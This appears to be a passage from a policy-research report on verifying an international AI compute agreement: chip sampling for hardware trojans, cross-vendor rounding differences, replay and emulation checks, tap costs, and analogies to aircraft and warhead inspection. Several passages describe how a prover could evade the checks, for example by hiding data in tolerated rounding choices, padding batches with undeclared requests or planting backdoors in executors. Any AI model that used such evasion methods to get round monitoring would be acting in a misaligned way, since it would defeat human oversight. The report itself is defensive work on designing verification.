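| Altered chips | Chance of sampling one when testing 1 in 1,000 | Share to test for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

A secret training run would require many altered chips, so sampling would probably expose it. Sampling is less likely to catch the theft of an AI model, which may require only one altered chip.

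Random distribution works better against small numbers of altered chips. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer a random selection of devices. If a saboteur altered 10 chips out of a million and a particular data centre received 1,000, the chance that it got at least one of the 10 would be about 1%. This helps less if the saboteur is willing to steal from any data centre.

All these figures assume that inspectors recognise an altered chip when they test it. If they recognise only half, the 63% falls to 39%, and if their equipment cannot detect the change, it falls to zero. The forum post *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* suggests mixing some deliberately altered chips into the batch. The organisers would record in advance which chips these were, so the share that inspectors found would show how good the inspection was.

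Inspectors might also lie, according to the post. An American laboratory could claim to have found a backdoor in a Chinese chip after destroying the evidence. To guard against this, inspectors might have to stop halfway and keep the remains, but it may then be impossible to prove which chip the remains came from.

Aarne and Petrie would add checks throughout production. Staff from both blocs would watch the factory, and manufacturing machines would need authorisation before they could produce a different design. An organisation other than the manufacturer would test the chips. A saboteur who exploited a weakness in one check would still have to get past the others.

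### One chip designed together?

Such a factory would need a design that both sides accept. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial chips are suitable, because makers hurry to release them and buyers can't easily judge their security. They see more promise in open projects such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4, an operating system core whose developers have mathematically proved important properties of its code.

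Publishing a design may not remove suspicion. The American government adopted the DES encryption standard in the 1970s after the NSA had influenced some of its numbers without explaining why, and many people suspected a backdoor. Cryptographers later found that the numbers made DES stronger against an attack that was not yet publicly known. Dual_EC_DRBG also contained unexplained numbers, and the suspicion of a backdoor in it seems to have been justified. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rival states could design a new chip together and justify every choice to each other, so that neither could include unexplained numbers.

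Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop pursuing processors that two rival states can both trust. His main evidence is the mostly unsuccessful effort to build them for nuclear arms control. CIVET, one of the simple systems researchers built, analysed radiation from a warhead and showed inspectors only whether the warhead had passed. An AI verification system has to do far more. Cankaya also wants one that engineers can install within weeks or months, but a new chip and a supervised factory would take years.

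The two positions conflict less than they seem. Cankaya's advice concerns general-purpose processors and AI accelerators, and his own system depends on splitters, one-way links and enclosures that both sides can inspect. Aarne and Petrie also expect different components to need different methods. They think experts could check a processor's logic after someone else had designed it, but the physical enclosure might have to be designed jointly because tamper protection is a less mature science.

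The main dispute is over small processors that do more than a splitter but much less than an accelerator. TrustGuard, a research system, put a separate checking circuit between an untrusted processor and the outside world. A prototype of that circuit took only 3,543 lines of code to describe, which suggests how small a useful processor of this kind could be. Experts from two countries could plausibly review that much code together. But TrustGuard's checker served a single owner, and no one has shown that rival governments would accept the same finished chip.

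Instead of building rival stacks, both blocs could review one open design, manufacture it in their own foundries, and compare the outputs of the two versions. An implant at one foundry would then cause a mismatch, so the Chinese government would not need to trust an American factory. A mistake in the common design would still affect both versions, so the reviewers would have to find it before production.

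## Can chips of different makes check each other's AI computations?

Comparing devices from rival makers works well only if working devices give the same answer. Two correctly working chips always compute the same hash from the same data, but AI accelerators often give slightly different results when running the same model. In *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026), Fuadi, Tian and colleagues ran a language model on an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI210 with identical weights and inputs. Neither chip was faulty, but fewer than one in ten output numbers matched in every bit.

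### Why the order of addition matters

AI chips store numbers in a small number of bits and round after most steps. In FP16, a common 16-bit format, the largest number is 65,504 and its nearest neighbour is 32 away. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show what happens when a chip adds the same three FP16 numbers in two orders:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

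In the second line, the format has no way to store −65,503, so the chip rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

Most differences are much smaller. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to adding 0.0001 ten thousand times. An Nvidia A100 returns 0.99999994 and an H100 returns 0.99999905. But a language model does so many additions that these differences can build up and change its answer. When asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, one model gave "yes" a probability of 38% on an A100 and 56% on an H100 with different software.

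The order of addition depends partly on the type of chip. Accelerators do most of their multiplication in special circuits, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Each circuit adds a fixed number of products at a time, and software can't change the grouping. The precision of the addition also varies between chip generations. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites experiments in which Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 kept 24, 25 and 26 bits respectively while adding.

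Software decides how to split a large multiplication into blocks and combine the results, and a new version may do this differently. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that a model's internal values differed by 1–5% between two versions of Nvidia's software.

The batch size, or the number of requests the chip processes together, changes the shape of the matrices, which may lead the software to divide them differently. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people sent requests at the same moment, though in Cankaya's tests the contents of those requests never affected it.

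All this can make a model's answers look random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off, produced 80 different answers. But when Cankaya kept the chip type, software, batch size and division of work among chips the same, the results were almost always identical, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions came from a few routines that add partial results in whatever order they finish.

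### Exact matching or a tolerance?

If a verifier re-ran an A100's work on an MI210 and required an exact match, nearly every honest record would cause a false alarm. Comparing only the text would cause fewer, but long answers still often differ. Fuadi and colleagues found that 93.5% of one model's short answers were identical on the two chips. For another model, which wrote 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time, only 34% of answers were identical.

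The verifier could accept small differences, but a prover could exploit that tolerance to hide information. If the verifier would accept either of two choices for 2% of tokens, the prover could hide one bit in each of those choices. A million tokens could then carry 20,000 hidden bits, enough for 78 encryption keys of 256 bits.

A tolerance for rounding differences can also hide a false claim. A prover might add undeclared requests to a batch, which would slightly change the rounding in the declared answers. A verifier that expected such differences would have no reason to investigate.

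### Fixing the order in advance

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for customers who send the same job to several computing companies. If the results differ, a referee compares hashes of the companies' intermediate results to find the first operation where they diverge, and recomputes only that operation. The customer gets the right answer as long as at least one company is honest.

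This works only if honest companies get identical results, so Arun and colleagues also wrote RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of addition. The chip can still calculate many entries of a matrix at once, but it adds the products for each entry one at a time, in a set order.

Tests of RepOps used four Nvidia graphics processors. With RepOps, running a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 58% longer than usual on an A100 and 218% longer on an older T4. Training it took 67% longer on the A100 and 374% longer on the T4. These comparisons used 32-bit arithmetic, but developers usually use faster formats with fewer bits, so the slowdown would probably be greater in practice. RepOps also works on only one processor at a time, whereas large models need many.

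A newer system in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) also gets identical results on different Nvidia chips by avoiding the tensor cores. Without them, most layers ran faster on an L40S than on an H100, because the H100's main advantage is its tensor cores.

Fuadi and colleagues found some evidence that a fixed order of addition would also work across makers. They multiplied the same matrices on Nvidia's A100 and AMD's MI210. With each maker's own software, 14,738 of 15,552 results differed. When both chips added the products one by one in the same order, none differed. Higher precision was a poor substitute. Switching the AMD chip to 32-bit arithmetic more than tripled the running time of an 8-billion-parameter model but raised the share of identical values only from 9% to 11%.

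The main drawback for an AI agreement is that the prover would have to run all its work in this slower way, because it can't predict which records the verifier will check.

### Testing whether the differences look honest

Karvonen and colleagues leave the prover's calculations alone and test the differences statistically. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise before picking the highest. If the prover reveals the seed that generated the noise, the verifier can add the same noise and predict nearly every token. For each one, it calculates

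gap = verifier's score for its own choice − verifier's score for the prover's token.

The gap is zero when the tokens match, and small when rounding has changed the choice between tokens with nearly equal scores. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and checks whether the average is within the range for honest hardware.

The tests covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on Nvidia's A100 and H200. More than 98% of tokens matched. The method needed 300 tokens to detect that a provider had secretly compressed a model's weights to 4 bits, and it did not slow the provider down. A version that also records small fingerprints of the model's internal values needed two tokens.

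Accepting more kinds of honest hardware weakens the test because it widens the honest range. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the basic test could no longer detect the smallest deviations once the range included both A100s and H200s. The fingerprint version needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect a subtle compression of that model's working memory when an H200 checked an A100, compared with 0.28 to detect it equally well when an H200 checked another H200. Both chips come from Nvidia, and nobody has reported how the test performs across makers.

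The test also scores many tokens together, so a prover that changes only a few may stay within the range of honest results. The test can limit how much information leaks, but it can't prevent all leaks.

### Imitating another chip's rounding

A verifier can find out the order in which the prover's chip adds numbers and imitate it, instead of making the chip follow a standard order. To learn which products a tensor core adds together, Badash and colleagues gave one group of products huge values that cancel out and gave the rest tiny values. If the core adds that group separately, the tiny values remain in the total. Otherwise, rounding removes them. From many such tests, they built a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces, bit for bit, the matrix multiplication results of three generations of Nvidia chips.

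Cankaya extended this approach to a whole language model, Qwen3-4B. Some of the work was laborious, such as building a 4-gigabyte table of outputs for every possible 32-bit input to imitate how Nvidia's chips calculate exponentials. The emulator matched every intermediate value in one of the model's two main kinds of layer on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In the other kind, attention, it matched all 71 million values in a test with 4,000 tokens.

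The prover can work at full speed and only has to record its chip type, model weights, software versions, batch sizes and how it divided the work among chips. The verifier does most of the extra work. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the basic arithmetic for re-running 3,200 sampled records a day would take about three large server processors. Cankaya expects emulation to multiply that by at least ten, but a tenfold increase would still require only about 30 processors.

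Exact replay also lets a verifier use rounding differences as evidence, because undeclared requests in a batch can change the last digits of the declared answers. Wimbauer and colleagues distinguished three types of Nvidia chip using only a model's text, and made no errors when deliberate randomness was off. But Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes give identical results, so an extra request may leave no trace.

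Some software gives the same answer at every batch size. This would simplify the prover's records but remove the clue about undeclared requests. It can also slow the system down. In *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed such software to ten ordinary ones cut a system's output from 845 tokens a second to about 415. DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its own version. Such software doesn't always guarantee exact results. *Vosti* (2026) found mismatches in the modes that two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, provide for this purpose.

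| Method | What the researchers tested | Hardware | Cost to the prover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order (Arun and colleagues) | DistilBERT, Llama 1B and 8B | Four Nvidia processors | 58–374% more running time | Identical results in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Statistical test (Karvonen and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Nvidia A100 and H200 | None for the basic version | Detects 4-bit compression within 300 tokens |
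| Emulation (Badash and colleagues) | Matrix multiplication | Three Nvidia generations | None | Every bit matches |
| Emulation (Cankaya) | Qwen3-4B | Nvidia A100, L40, L40S and H100 | Record-keeping | Every bit matches in the tested layers |

Emulation is the most promising of these methods for a verifier that wants diverse hardware. Re-running the work on the same type of chip is the easiest way to get an exact match, but one backdoor could then corrupt both the original and the check. An emulator can run on a processor from an unrelated maker.

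Cankaya's emulator is not ready for an agreement that limits training. It works only for running finished models, and training software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. It also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include most leading models.

### Chinese accelerators are still untested

None of these methods has been tested on a Chinese accelerator. Some researchers have taken a first step by measuring how much results differ between chips. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 AI models by recombining parts of real ones, then ran them on chips from five makers. Even allowing for small differences, results from Huawei's Ascend 910B differed from those of an Nvidia H200 on 5.1% of the models that ran on all the chips, compared with 0.2% for AMD's MI300X.

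Wen and colleagues found 13 faulty operations in Huawei's software, most of them used in training, so some of its mismatches were not harmless rounding. The models were artificial, so the false-alarm rate in real audits could differ from 5.1%. But an American verifier that re-ran Chinese work on Nvidia chips would have to distinguish cheating from both software bugs and rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also studies how much AI outputs vary, including on an Ascend chip, but it doesn't test a way to verify them.

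Researchers could probably extend emulation to Ascend without Huawei's help, because finding out how a chip rounds only requires running test programs on it. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* has already done this for the matrix circuits in three generations of AMD accelerators.

### A small chip that does the comparing

Whichever method the verifier uses, it needs trusted hardware to check the result. In the audit computers described earlier, the small chip, which Cankaya calls the "instructor", does this. It sends the inputs to an untrusted accelerator, the "executor", without revealing the prover's claimed result, then compares the executor's output with that claim itself.

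Before the executor runs a program, the instructor also checks that both governments have signed it. The instructor's tasks are simple enough for an FPGA, perhaps a custom one, while the executor can be an ordinary commercial accelerator.

Exact replay keeps the instructor simple, because the instructor only has to check whether two bit strings match. With a tolerance, it would also need a statistical test and a list of acceptable differences, which means more code to trust.

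Withholding the claimed result doesn't fully protect against a backdoor planted by the prover. The prover could hide the false result in the inputs, or it could build a rule for generating false results into the backdoor and use the same rule in its own records. The danger is greatest when the executor is the same make as the prover's chips, but using the same make is also the easiest way to get matching rounding.

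One solution is for the verifier to emulate the executor's chip on ordinary processors and repeat a random tenth of its jobs. If the prover needed the executor to falsify 30 results, the chance that the verifier would repeat none of those jobs would be 0.9^30, or about 4%.

With this division of labour, accelerators and their memory and packaging therefore don't need several independent suppliers. A fault in the executor will usually cause a false alarm, which the verifier can investigate. The verifier still needs one accelerator that the prover doesn't control, or enough ordinary processors to check the one it uses. For small samples, it could use emulation instead of an accelerator.

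The instructors still need separate supply chains, because a corrupt instructor could approve a false claim. The network taps that record the evidence and the transceivers that carry it need them too. Using different suppliers would do little to stop leaks, because one leaky executor is enough to cause a leak. The prover therefore still has to rely on the guarded room.

The emulator could become a new shared weakness. If all three audit computers ran the same copy, a hidden rule in its code could make them all accept a false result, while an accidental mistake would more often make them reject a genuine one. Cankaya has published the source code, so each government could inspect it, or write its own version and test both versions against real chips.

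## What diversity is affordable, and in which parts of the system?

Diversity is cheapest in the small devices that record and compare evidence, which also most need separate supply chains. A second set of network taps for the edge of a very large data centre costs less than $1 million. A new accelerator design costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a new factory costs tens of billions, so a verifier is unlikely to pay for either.

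### Five ways to add a source

The most expensive option is a new leading-edge factory. In April 2024 TSMC put the cost of its first three factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. It announced the first in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A verifier that wanted a foundry independent of TSMC would also need another company able to run the factory. Rapidus plans to start mass production five years after its founding.

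Designing a new accelerator is much cheaper. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated in 2018 that a complex chip for a 5-nanometre process would cost about $540 million to design, including software and testing. Designs for newer processes cost more. Google took 15 months to develop its first TPU and deploy it in its data centres, but that chip was far simpler than today's accelerators.

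The same consultancy's figure for a 65-nanometre process, which is old enough for many foundries to offer, was about $29 million. A custom security chip might cost less because it is small, though its maker has to add defences against physical attack and usually pay for certification. Development time may be a bigger problem than cost. The OpenTitan project became public in 2019, and Google began producing OpenTitan chips in 2025. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) estimates that custom verification chips will take six to ten years from specification to installation throughout a data centre.

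FPGAs avoid most of that wait because they are already on sale. Cankaya's study of network taps puts the price of a suitable mid-range FPGA at about $4,000 in volume, and the hardware for a complete passive tap at less than $10,000. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than labor. Five engineers at an assumed $200,000 a year each would cost $500,000 for six months.

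The cheapest option is a simple chip made with open design tools at a small foundry. The American company Efabless sold places on shared production runs until it closed in 2025. A customer paid $9,750 for about 100 chips of its own design, made on SkyWater's 130-nanometre process in the United States. Engineers could lay out these chips with free software instead of tools from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens. The chips' circuits are also larger than those of modern chips, which makes them easier to inspect.

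Such a chip could compare two results or pass on a signal, but it would be too slow to hash the traffic of a large data centre. It would also need extra work to protect a key against physical attack. If every maker used the same free tools, the tools themselves would become a shared dependency.

| Option | Approximate cost | Time | What it makes more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge factory | $22 billion | 4–5 years | Foundry |
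| Accelerator design | $540 million | 15 months for the first TPU, probably longer now | Accelerator logic |
| Custom security chip | $29 million | About 6 years for OpenTitan | Root of trust |
| Demonstration gateway with FPGAs | $500,000 | A few months | Monitoring equipment |
| 100 chips made with open tools | $10,000, plus engineers' time | Several months | Design tools and foundry |

A verifier that only needs different accelerators for its audit computers can avoid these development costs by buying existing models from Nvidia, AMD or Huawei, whose other customers have already paid for the designs.

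### A budget for 100,000 accelerators

Governments and companies could reject a verification system that costs too much. Cankaya aims to keep the cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. The study of network taps sets a stricter upper limit of 5% for the taps alone.

A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would spend $4 billion on them at an assumed $40,000 each. A budget of 1% of that is $40 million, 5% is $200 million, and 10% is $400 million.

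The taps at the edge of the building add little to any of these budgets. Cankaya estimates that they would cost $885,000 for a data centre with 200,000 accelerators, about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Colossus 1. Colossus 1 is smaller, but even at the full $885,000 per set, three complete sets from different makers would cost about $2.7 million.

Taps inside the data centre cost more because they handle far more traffic. Cankaya estimates that taps on the links to storage, which show what models and datasets the accelerators load, would cost 0.3–0.5% of the data centre's total cost. Taps on the optical links between accelerators would add 0.2–1.5%. Applied to the $4 billion of accelerators, these shares come to $12–20 million and $8–60 million. The real figures would be somewhat higher because the total cost also includes buildings, cooling and other equipment.

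The audit computers are affordable too. If each of the three racks held 72 accelerators at the same price, the accelerators would cost $8.6 million.

Aarne and Petrie give an example in which security parts add 5% to the cost of an AI chip, and a second set from a rival bloc raises this to 10%. They chose these numbers as an illustration and did not calculate them from a design. At that rate, adding a second set to every accelerator in this data centre would cost another $200 million, or $2,000 per accelerator.

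| Budget | Per accelerator | What a verifier could buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, or $40 million | $400 | Edge taps from three makers, one set of storage taps and three audit racks, for $23–31 million |
| 5%, or $200 million | $2,000 | All of the above, taps between accelerators and two new security-chip designs, for $89–149 million |
| 10%, or $400 million | $4,000 | Security parts from two rival blocs on every accelerator, with nothing left for taps |

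Even the largest budget would not cover a new accelerator design, and a factory would cost more than five times as much as the accelerators it would help check. Sharing design costs among many data centres makes them more affordable. For ten data centres of this size, a $540 million accelerator design would be 1.35% of their combined hardware cost, but a $22 billion factory would still be 55%.

Downtime can cost more than the equipment. Cankaya gives the example of a group of 256 accelerators that earns $100,000 a day by answering users' requests. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators has about 390 such groups, so if a faulty tap cut off the whole building for a day, the operator would lose about $39 million, nearly the entire 1% budget. Some of that budget therefore has to go on spare taps, which keep traffic moving when one breaks. The spares can be identical if they are only needed to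 replace worn-out parts.

### How much risk does the money remove?

The beta-factor model gives a rough comparison of these purchases. As before, each device has a 1% chance of failing, and β is the fraction of failures with a shared cause. The β values below are assumptions: 0.4 when the devices share an important supplier and 0.1 when they share little.

| Purchase | Extra cost | β | Chance that all fail | Improvement over one |
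|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second set of edge taps, same FPGA maker | $0.9 million | 0.4 | 0.40% | 2.5 times |
| Second set of edge taps, different FPGA maker and foundry | $0.9 million | 0.1 | 0.11% | 9 times |
| Second and third sets of edge taps | $1.8 million | 0.1 | 0.10% | 10 times |
| Second security-chip design | $29 million | 0.1 | 0.11% | 9 times |
| Second set of security parts on each accelerator | $200 million | 0.1 | 0.11% | 9 times |
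| New accelerator design, same foundry | $540 million | 0.4 | 0.40% | 2.5 times |
| New accelerator design and new foundry | $22.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.11% | 9 times |

Choosing a different FPGA maker for the second set of taps makes that set nine times as useful at little or no extra cost. Getting the same improvement for accelerators from a new design and a new factory would cost about 25,000 times as much. But the options in the table protect different parts of the system, so a verifier can't buy only the cheapest one.

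Suppose a cheater can succeed by defeating any one of three parts: the taps, the security chips or the small "instructor" chips that compare results in the audit computers. If each part has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 3%. Adding a second make of tap reduces this to 2.1%, and a third leaves it at 2.1% because nearly all the remaining risk is in the other two parts. Adding a second make of all three parts reduces it to 0.3%. The verifier should therefore get two good sources for every part whose failure alone would defeat the system before paying for a third source of any part.

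### Links that only the accelerator's maker can tap

Money is less useful inside the racks, where accelerators often communicate over copper cables. A glass splitter can copy the light in an optical fibre, but copper needs an active chip to read the signal and send it on. Cankaya describes adding a monitoring output either to the switch that connects the accelerators or to a retimer, a chip that cleans up signals on the cable. Either option needs help from the component's manufacturer and at least a year of preparation.

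Nvidia makes the switches in its own racks, so a verifier that used them to monitor the accelerators would rely on a device supplied by the accelerators' designer. The retimer would come from another company, such as Credo, but it would slow down the fastest links in the data centre.

Taps outside these groups miss traffic that stays inside them. Cankaya notes that a group of Google's TPUs can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, enough to finish an entire advanced training run without sending traffic past a tap between groups. The verifier would then have to rely on the edge and storage taps, which is another reason to buy those from more than one maker.

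### The Boeing 777: different processors, one program

Aircraft makers have faced a similar choice about which parts to duplicate. On Boeing's 777, which entered service in 1995, electrical signals and computers replace most of the cables between the pilot and the wings. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in computing, electrical power, hydraulic power and communications. Three primary flight computers calculate how the control surfaces should move, and the majority overrules a computer that disagrees. Each computer contains three channels with different processors, from Intel, Motorola and AMD.

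Boeing had planned to make the software diverse too. According to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), the company first assigned three separate teams at its supplier, GEC-Avionics, to write the flight-control code. The teams kept asking Boeing to clarify its specification, which slowed the work, and Boeing eventually had one team write a single program for all three computers. Different compilers then translated that program into instructions for the different processors.

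The design protected the aircraft from a mistake in a single processor or compiler. But all the channels shared a program and specification, and the computers exchanged data through the same type of connection. The final software still arrived 11 months late, four weeks before Boeing delivered the first aircraft.

On an early test flight, the computers shut down all rudder control because of a mistake they shared. The programmers had not anticipated how far the tail would bend when the rudder moved, so when the rudder's sensors reported about two degrees more movement than the computers had commanded, the computers treated the difference as a fault. A vote among different processors could not help, because they all applied the same rule.

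Boeing solved the problem by accepting a wider range of readings. A verifier could face the same choice if an honest data centre kept breaking a badly chosen limit, but loosening the limit would also make cheating harder to detect.

Redundancy also caused problems. For a time, the data connection crashed when all three flight computers ran together, although each could work alone. One of the chips for that connection usually worked when it came from one supplier, but only sporadically when it came from another. Adding a second supplier of taps could cause similar delays, so the two suppliers' taps need to be tested together before an agreement depends on them.

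If the flight computers fail, a 777 pilot can switch them off and send commands directly to the electronics that move the control surfaces. FlightGlobal describes these electronics as primarily analogue, so they differ from the flight computers much more than one digital processor differs from another. A verifier could get a similar benefit by pairing its taps with simple power meters, which are unlikely to share a programming mistake with the taps.

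### Checking warheads with an Apple II

Engineers in nuclear arms control instead make one device simple enough that both sides might trust it. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but detailed radiation measurements would reveal the warhead's design. Information barriers such as CIVET therefore show only whether the object has passed.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews the earlier attempts. Many of the systems used ordinary commercial processors, and some ran DOS or Windows. A British–Norwegian project used a simpler 8-bit chip and published its software and circuit diagrams. None of these systems satisfied both the warhead owner and the inspectors.

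Kütt and Glaser built their prototype inspection system around an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip. Enthusiasts have photographed the whole circuit and reproduced it transistor by transistor, so an inspector knows what a genuine 6502 should contain. The chip's age also offers protection, because its makers could hardly have planted a useful backdoor for an inspection system designed forty years later.

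The prototype counts gamma rays from an object and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It compares the count in each group, *M*, with the count from a trusted example, *T*, by adding up

(*M* − *T*)² / *T*

over all the groups. A large total means that the object does not match. In 150 measurements of a matching radioactive source and 150 of a slightly different one, the totals separated the two clearly. Each measurement would take two to three minutes at the count rate expected in a real inspection, and the program occupies only about 4,000 bytes.

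The experiment used weak laboratory sources in a mock warhead, so it did not show that the device could identify a real weapon or that a government would allow it near one. Kütt and Glaser also had not shown that a particular chip was a genuine, unaltered 6502. They planned to examine chips with X-ray microscopes or find ways to confirm their age. Factories still make the 6502, but a new one would lack the protection that comes from age. The prototype also needed newer parts, including a ready-made high-voltage supply and a circuit that turns the detector's signals into numbers.

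Such old chips are far too slow for network taps under an AI agreement. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 accelerators sends out 96 million bytes a second, and the Apple's processor runs at a million cycles a second, so it would have one cycle for every 96 bytes. But if an audit system checked 3,200 records a day, the same chip would have 27 million cycles for each record. That should be enough to compare two short results, though other hardware would have to re-run the AI work and check any signatures.

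### Proofs that do not depend on the chip

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace some of the trust in hardware. They let one party show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A dishonest chip has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement, so it matters much less who made the chip. The verifier can check the proof at home on its own computers, which can come from as many manufacturers as it likes.

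Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to apply such proofs to the training of large AI models:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes that fix the training data, the model's starting weights and the training procedure.
2. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results, while network taps hash the traffic between machines.
3. An auditor picks a training step and some of its results at random.
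4. The developer re-runs that step and proves that the chosen results follow from the declared data and procedure and match the recorded traffic.

The proof for a whole run would be only about 200 kilobytes. If 1% of the results in a checked calculation are false, a random check of 4,605 results will miss every false one with probability 0.99^4,605, or about 10⁻²⁰. The check is much weaker against small changes, with only about a 37% chance of catching a false result if one in 10,000 is false.

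Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, much less than the six to ten years they estimate for custom chips. FPGA taps, which this comparison leaves out, could be ready sooner than either. They also assume progress on thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust a model's weights, for a model with at least a million parameters. Nobody has done this, and the method might need a redesign if it turns out to be impossible. The first version would not cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which developers use widely.

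The proofs would add an estimated 2–10% to the cost of training, mostly because the accelerators would have to add numbers in a repeatable order. In the example data centre, losing 2–10% of computing power is equivalent to idling 2,000 to 10,000 accelerators that cost $80–400 million in total. Proofs could therefore cost the prover more than several complete sets of taps.

Proofs also do not make the taps unnecessary. Without an outside record of the traffic, a developer could invent consistent records for a training run that never took place. A valid proof about a declared run also does not show that the data centre did no other work. Cankaya therefore treats proofs as a possible later replacement for the audit computers and keeps the taps in both versions of his system.

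### Recognising a chip by its timing

An accelerator's attestation normally depends on a key that its maker installed. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program that identifies graphics processors without using such a key. The program measures how long each of a processor's computing units takes to read data from different parts of its memory. These delays depend on the chip's physical layout, so they form a fingerprint that the maker doesn't have to sign.

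The method gave clear results on five rented Nvidia processors. Over six hours of heavy use, the typical variation in one chip's delays was only 0.09 clock cycles. On a B200, which joins two pieces of silicon, reading across the join took 30 cycles longer. An older V100 showed no such division. The delays were also enough to tell an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000 apart without error.

Those last two are different products, but a verifier also needs to tell one B200 from another. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for evidence that this is possible. A data centre with 100,000 identical accelerators contains nearly five billion pairs, so even a very low rate of accidental matches could matter.

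The program takes about 2.5 seconds per chip, so scanning 100,000 accelerators would take roughly 70 accelerator-hours in total. It could expose a replaced chip even if the prover had stolen the maker's signing keys, which makes it a useful second source of evidence about the chip's identity. But it does not show what work the chip does. The operator can also refuse to run the program, and Alpay and Alpay recommend it for cooperative hosts. A state that controlled all the software around the chip might be able to falsify the timings.

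### What inspectors can replace

People can do some of the jobs that diverse hardware would otherwise do. Cankaya's design uses guards, cameras and inspections to make sure cables go where they should and nobody opens the equipment. The inspectors don't have to search inside chips for backdoors. With reliable guards, the two sides would have less need for several kinds of tamper-proof enclosure.

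Round-the-clock inspection is expensive, however. One post takes about five full-time staff, allowing for leave. Twenty posts would need 100 people and cost $20 million a year, assuming $200,000 per person. Over five years, that is $100 million, or 2.5% of the cost of the accelerators in the example. After equipment, the 1% budget has $9–17 million left, which would not cover the first year of staffing. A system could meet the 1% target if it had far fewer posts or if governments paid for the staff separately.

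Inspectors also can't check millions of AI tasks a day, so they can't replace the taps or the audit computers. Like chips, inspectors can share weaknesses. If one government recruits and pays the whole team, it could corrupt everyone at once. Cankaya suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other. Aarne and Petrie apply a similar idea to testing, by sending finished security processors to different facilities at random. A second testing laboratory adds no new chip design, but a saboteur could no longer rely on corrupting a single laboratory.
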